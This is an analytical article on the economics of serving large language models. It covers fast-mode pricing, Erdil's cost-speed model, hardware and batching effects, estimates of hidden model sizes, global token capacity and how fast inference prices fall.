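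Those terms are out of date. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page still advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed, but the price for Opus 5.5 is $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard $20. OpenAI also charges double for its fast mode, and *Fast mode for API Customers* gives the same maximum of 2.5 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's faster service, Ultrafast, costs six times the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) gives its speed as up to eight times the standard.

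| Service | Speed, up to | Price | Break-even α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, at launch | 2.5 times | 6 times | 1.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 8 times | 6 times | 0.86 |

OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra until the end of February 2027, and six times the standard rate after that.

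No single α describes all of the two companies' customers. If every customer had an α of 3, a service 2.5 times as fast would be worth almost 16 times the price, and nobody would buy the standard one. But both companies still sell standard speed, and they sell batch processing at half price to customers who can wait.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The speeds are maximums, and Anthropic's higher price also applies to input tokens, although the speedup is mainly in output. Prices include profit margins, so the drop from six times to twice the standard price doesn't show that the cost of providing the extra speed fell by two-thirds.

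### Assumptions that have aged

Some of the new speeds come from hardware unlike any in the paper, though Nvidia's systems have changed too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, 14 times the standard speed.

Nvidia now connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, rather than eight in a server. Pope analysed this system in his lecture for Patel. If the constants in Erdil's full model carry over to the new hardware, its delay formula predicts that an all-reduce for an instance of 64 GPUs takes about 24 microseconds across eight servers but 15 within one rack. The shorter delay moves the frontier towards higher speeds, mostly for models that need more than eight GPUs. Faster communication software, like the all-reduce that Taneja and colleagues cut to 2.44 microseconds, has the same effect.

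Memory and arithmetic have also improved. Pope puts the memory bandwidth of Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell, at about 20 terabytes per second, six times the H100's. By the cube-root rule, this alone would raise top speed by about 80% at short contexts. At long contexts, where reading the cache takes most of the time, it would cut the GPU time per token by a factor of six.

Blackwell GPUs can also perform 4-bit arithmetic. *The economics of speculative decoding* assumes 9 × 10^15 FLOP per second and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for a B200. This gives a critical batch size of 281 for a dense model, close to the H100's 303. A provider therefore needs about as many simultaneous users as with an H100, but the B200 performs arithmetic nine times as fast as an H100 does at 16 bits. This lowers the cost per token unless the rental price rises by the same factor.

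Speculative decoding has become better at guessing ahead, which favours speed, but checking the guesses now adds more time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token to 6 of 256 experts, plus one that is always active. In a small batch, each proposed token is likely to need experts that the GPUs would not otherwise read. This extra reading shrinks once the batch is well above about 43 tokens. Compressed attention also leaves less spare arithmetic capacity for checking guesses. On a B200, latent attention like DeepSeek-V3's is just below the arithmetic limit with one token and above it with two.

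*The economics of speculative decoding* concludes that a provider would do better not to speculate at some small batch sizes. Speculative decoding therefore improves the frontier less for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. The top speed in Erdil's results for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, assumes a batch of one, where this problem is worst.

New attention designs make long contexts much cheaper, so the $6.06 calculation does not apply to models that use them. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between compressing the context by a factor of 128 and selecting about 512 positions to attend to. Pope told Patel that in some of DeepSeek's published designs, cache reads grow only with the square root of context length.

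Erdil also assumed that every request in a batch has the same context length. Real services can mix long requests with short ones, so that the GPUs do arithmetic for the short requests while they read the long ones' caches. This lowers the average cost, although he expected only limited gains. It may also slow the short requests, which have to wait for the whole pass to finish.

### What a partly idle GPU costs

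All the predicted costs assume full batches. Patil measured what happens without them, by sending between 1 and 200 requests per second to each of his setups. Every request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on one H100, at $6.98 an hour:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Tokens per second that 99% of users got or exceeded |
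|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 143 |
| 10 | $0.79 | 81 |
| 25 | $0.37 | 26 |
| 50 | $0.32 | 14 |
| 100 | $0.31 | 13 |

At one request per second, the measured speed is close to the 155 tokens per second that Erdil's efficiencies give for a single user. At high demand, the GPU's output peaked at 6,238 tokens per second, well short of the 44,000 or so that the one-GPU formula gives with the same efficiencies. The GPU also had to process two input tokens for every output token, which explains a factor of three. Even allowing for that, it produced less than half of the predicted output. The formula also leaves out the KV cache.

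Adding users also slowed each user down, whereas the one-GPU model predicts no slowdown up to the critical batch size. Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found the same slowdown with a 32-billion-parameter model on two A800 GPUs. Going from 8 simultaneous requests to 128 cut the cost of a fixed set of tasks by a factor of 3.7, but each user's speed fell from 31 to 7 tokens per second.

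Across all of Patil's models and formats on H100s, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens. When he required that 99% of requests receive their first token within 300 milliseconds and later ones at 20 per second or faster, the cheapest setup that met the requirement cost 13% to 91% more than the cheapest overall.

Demand that varies over the day raises the average cost per token because the provider also pays for the quiet hours. If the GPU in the table spent half its time at 25 requests per second and half at one, the average cost would be about $0.70 per million tokens, nearly twice the cost at a steady 25. But in the one setup where Patil tested short bursts, making arrivals more irregular hardly changed the cost.

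## What can the model tell a forecaster, and where does it mislead?

Developers publish their prices, and anyone can time how fast their models answer, but most companies keep the sizes of their best models secret. In December 2024, Erdil ran Epoch's internal version of the model backwards to estimate size from speed and price.

### Guessing the size of a secret model

Erdil took GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters and calculated cost-speed frontiers for it and for scaled-down copies of it, running on H200s at $3 an hour. He compared these with GPT-4o, which OpenAI served at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30 per million. Allowing for some markup over GPU costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that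 this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rougher. He guessed that it had 400 billion parameters. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, and a very well optimised service might have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged a significant markup, so he inferred that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4. He also noticed that Sonnet barely slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context.

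A model's speed and price set only an upper limit on its size. A small model can be slow because its provider uses large batches or old chips, or expensive because customers are willing to pay. But a large model can't be both faster and cheaper than its frontier allows, unless the provider has better hardware or software than the forecaster assumes, or sells at a loss. Erdil had to guess the markup to get from the upper limit to an estimate.

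### Active or total parameters?

Many readers objected that the cost of a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters, so one can't infer its total parameter count from speed and price. Erdil replied in Epoch AI's next newsletter that this is true only when arithmetic limits the GPUs, as it does in prefill and in slow decoding with large batches. Fast decoding uses batches too small for arithmetic to be the limit.

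He used GPT-4 as an example and worked out how large a dense model would have to be to match it on each kind of cost:

| Cost | Equivalent dense model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion parameters |
| Memory reads | 1.8 trillion |
| Number of layers | 400 billion |
| Data sent between GPUs | 635 billion |

For fast decoding with short inputs, he ignored arithmetic and took a weighted geometric mean of the rest, with half the weight on memory reads and a quarter on each of the others:

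1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25 ≈ 950 billion

GPT-4 uses an eighth of its experts for each token. His rule of thumb is that a model this sparse decodes like a dense model half its size when served fast. The weighting behind this rule is his judgement and assumes that memory reads and communication matter about equally. When served slowly, GPT-4 behaves like a 275-billion-parameter model.

The reply works less well for sparser models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. Erdil's general formula, which divides the total parameters by (number of experts)^0.44 / (active experts)^0.63, makes it equivalent to a dense model of about 217 billion. But in the main predictions of his 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 runs at 116 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at 107. By the square-root rule, 116 tokens per second is the speed of a dense model with about 60 billion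 parameters, less than a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's size. It reaches that speed partly by using 54 GPUs instead of 7, which is why it costs four times as much per token. Someone who saw only the price couldn't tell whether it reflected this extra cost or a higher markup.

### Small errors in speed become large errors in size

If speed falls with the square root of size, then estimated size falls with the square of speed. A forecaster who doesn't realize that something other than size has doubled a model's speed will therefore think the model is four times smaller than it is. Erdil quoted speeds of 100 to 150 tokens per second for GPT-4o. If GPT-4 Turbo had 1.8 trillion parameters, the square-root rule alone would put GPT-4o at about 540 billion parameters at the lower speed and 240 billion at the higher.

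Software can easily cause such an error. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote the serving software for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With more than a hundred simultaneous sessions, the new software gave each user twice the speed of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, on the same type of chip. Speculative decoding and fast modes also raise speed without changing the model. An outsider also may not know which chips a provider uses.

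Epoch has since become more cautious. In a footnote to its May 2026 article on computing capacity, it compared GPT-5.5 with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Both ran at about 35 tokens per second, so speed alone would suggest they were similar in size. But GPT-5.5's price was 7.5 times as high. Epoch guessed that OpenAI kept half the price as gross margin and that Kimi's developer sold close to cost, which leaves a 3.75-fold difference in cost per token. It concluded only that GPT-5.5 was significantly larger, without estimating by how much.

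### Erdil's forecasts

Erdil also gave an 80% chance, in the December 2024 newsletter, that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He thought two of the causes of shrinking models, a sudden jump in demand and a change in how developers balanced model size against training data, would not repeat. He gave a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

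Nobody outside the companies can check the 80% forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed the sizes of the models he had in mind. Kimi K2.6, which has fewer parameters than GPT-4, scored about as well on Epoch's capabilities index as GPT-5 had in August 2025. This shows that by 2026 a developer could reach that level without a model larger than GPT-4, but it is indirect evidence for the forecast because it doesn't show how large GPT-5 was. The 60% forecast runs into 2028.

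He also estimated that current hardware could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters, about 50 times as many as GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens per second for $3,000 per million output tokens. The speed fits his later paper, in which GPT-4 reaches at most 106 tokens per second; dividing that by the square root of 50 gives about 15. At that speed, one stream of text would cost $162 an hour, which explains his remark that such a model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person. He expected customers to prefer models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that use more tokens for reasoning. GPT-5.5's price of about $30 per million output tokens is consistent with that, although someone may have built a much larger model for internal use.

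### How many AI workers can a stock of chips run?

Forecasters who want to know how much work AI systems could do often need two numbers: how many copies can run at once, and how fast each one works. In Erdil's model, the same GPUs determine both. His results for Llama 3.1 405B show what a million H100s could do in two setups:

| | Preferred setup | Fastest setup |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each stream | 61 | 122 |
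| GPUs per instance | 8 | 48 |
| Requests per instance | 58 | 1 |
| Instances | 125,000 | about 21,000 |
| Simultaneous streams | 7.25 million | about 21,000 |
| Total tokens per second | 442 million | 2.5 million |
| GPU cost per million tokens | $1.31 | about $219 |

Doubling the speed cuts the number of streams by a factor of about 350. A forecaster who multiplied the highest number of streams by the highest speed would get 885 million tokens per second. That is twice the chips' maximum output in the preferred setup and about 350 times their maximum output in the fastest one.

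The 21,000 figure is extreme. If the provider added a few requests to each instance, the requests would share the parameter reads and need only a little extra communication, so a slightly lower speed would allow several times as many streams. But each point on the frontier pairs one speed with one number of streams, and a forecaster has to take both from the same point.

Measurements on recent hardware show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two published results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. Each user received 31.9 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 160.9 with five. That fivefold gain in speed came with a drop in total output from about 49,000 tokens per second to about 800. The first token reached 90% of users within 9.2 seconds at the higher load and within 0.2 seconds at the lower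 one.

One stream's worth of capacity could support several agents, because an agent spends part of its time waiting for programs to run. The number of agents it could support also depends heavily on which model they use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

### How many tokens could the world generate?

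Epoch's May 2026 article, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, used a similar model to estimate world capacity. It assumed that all of the world's GB200 and GB300 GPUs were serving Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72, with each user receiving at least 35 tokens per second. There were 3.4 million of these GPUs at the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI calculated arithmetic and memory access for both phases of a request. A provider can use arithmetic capacity that is idle during decoding to prefill the next batch, so the phases overlap:

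time per batch = max( arithmetic in both phases , memory access in both phases )

For B requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each, a GB200 rack needs 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for memory access. These times are equal at about 870 simultaneous users per rack, which is the limit. Speculative decoding roughly triples decoding output at a given batch size when memory is the bottleneck. It doesn't speed up prefill, so Epoch put the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times.

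Erdil calculated communication delays, whereas Epoch fitted three parameters to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The best fit was 65% of the quoted arithmetic rate, 30% of the quoted memory bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass. The low bandwidth figure partly reflects time spent moving data between GPUs, so it isn't directly comparable with Erdil's 75%. The delay alone would limit a user to 200 passes per second.

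The runs came from InferenceX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis updates continuously. *About InferenceX* explains that companies often submit software built specially for a benchmark, which makes results look better than everyday performance, and that InferenceX tries to avoid this. Before calibration, Epoch's equations overestimated the output in these runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in runs with high output, and calibration only lowered the estimate for a full GB200 rack from roughly 600,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. But even the largest runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the world total relies on extrapolation.

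| Input and output tokens per request | World capacity, output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

Input length changes the estimate by a factor of 40, more than any of the fitted parameters does. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agentic sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial services, which makes the lower estimates for long inputs more relevant and Erdil's short-context tables less relevant. But Epoch treated each request as a new conversation whose whole input needed prefill. In the *AgentX* test, more than 95% of the input was already in the KV cache from earlier turns, so real capacity for agents may be higher than 500 million.

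Epoch projected that capacity to serve a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with the world's arithmetic capacity. Its best proxies for demand, the tokens processed by Google and by all providers, were growing about tenfold a year. If software engineers who use AI every day all used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. At the medium input length, supply is 30 times the lower figure but only 1.5 times the upper one. If both growth rates continued, demand would catch up in about three years from the lower figure, or in under five months from the upper one. The demand estimates are weaker than the supply estimates because the token counts include both large and small models and Epoch had to guess the ratio of input to output tokens.

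In November 2026, Epoch replaced raw arithmetic speed with a broader measure of a chip's value for serving models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips and expresses each chip's performance as a multiple of a GB300's. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A forecaster who counted only arithmetic would have missed much of the growth. Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the rate of the demand proxies.

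### Cost per token, price and cost per task

If demand does outgrow supply, providers can charge more for tokens from large models even though their GPUs cost no more to run. The price of a token and the cost of generating it can therefore move in opposite directions. What a customer pays for a finished piece of work depends on still more:

cost of a completed task = GPU cost per token × markup × tokens per attempt × number of attempts + cost of checking

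Erdil's model calculates only the GPU cost per token, and only for a known architecture on known hardware.

Most statements about how fast AI is getting cheaper concern the cost of reaching a given level of performance, not the cost of serving a particular model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because developers can charge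 a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

Most of the fall comes from newer, often smaller models that reach the same score. Better hardware cannot explain a fall of this size. Erdil found that each new generation of GPU, from the V100 to the A100 to the H100, raised speed at a fixed cost per token by only about 25%.

Erdil's model can calculate the savings from replacing a language model with a smaller one that performs as well, once the smaller one exists. By December 2024, Llama 3.3 70B performed better overall than the original GPT-4. In Erdil's tables, GPT-4 costs $4.53 per million tokens and a 70-billion-parameter Llama costs $0.27, a 17-fold difference on the same H100s. A factor of about two comes from storing Llama's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, and the rest comes from Llama's smaller size. But Erdil's model takes the architecture as an input, and its equations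 don't relate parameter count to capability. It could not have predicted in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, that 70 billion parameters would soon be enough to match GPT-4's performance.

Estimates of how fast prices fall each year differ widely, mainly because researchers measure different things. In March 2025, Epoch AI used prices per token and found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range, 5-fold to 10-fold, partly because it counts the cost of completing a whole benchmark. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer because it writes more tokens. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* adds that prices have fallen more slowly for open models. Several companies can sell the same open model, which limits margins, so part of the decline for closed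 models may come from shrinking margins.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures price in several ways, using about 21,000 posted prices. The price of an unchanged model fell by roughly 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52%, although this result changed considerably when benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data were left out. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A forecaster who applies the 13-fold decline to the cost of an AI worker assumes that the worker keeps doing the same tasks to the same standard, with no more reasoning than before.
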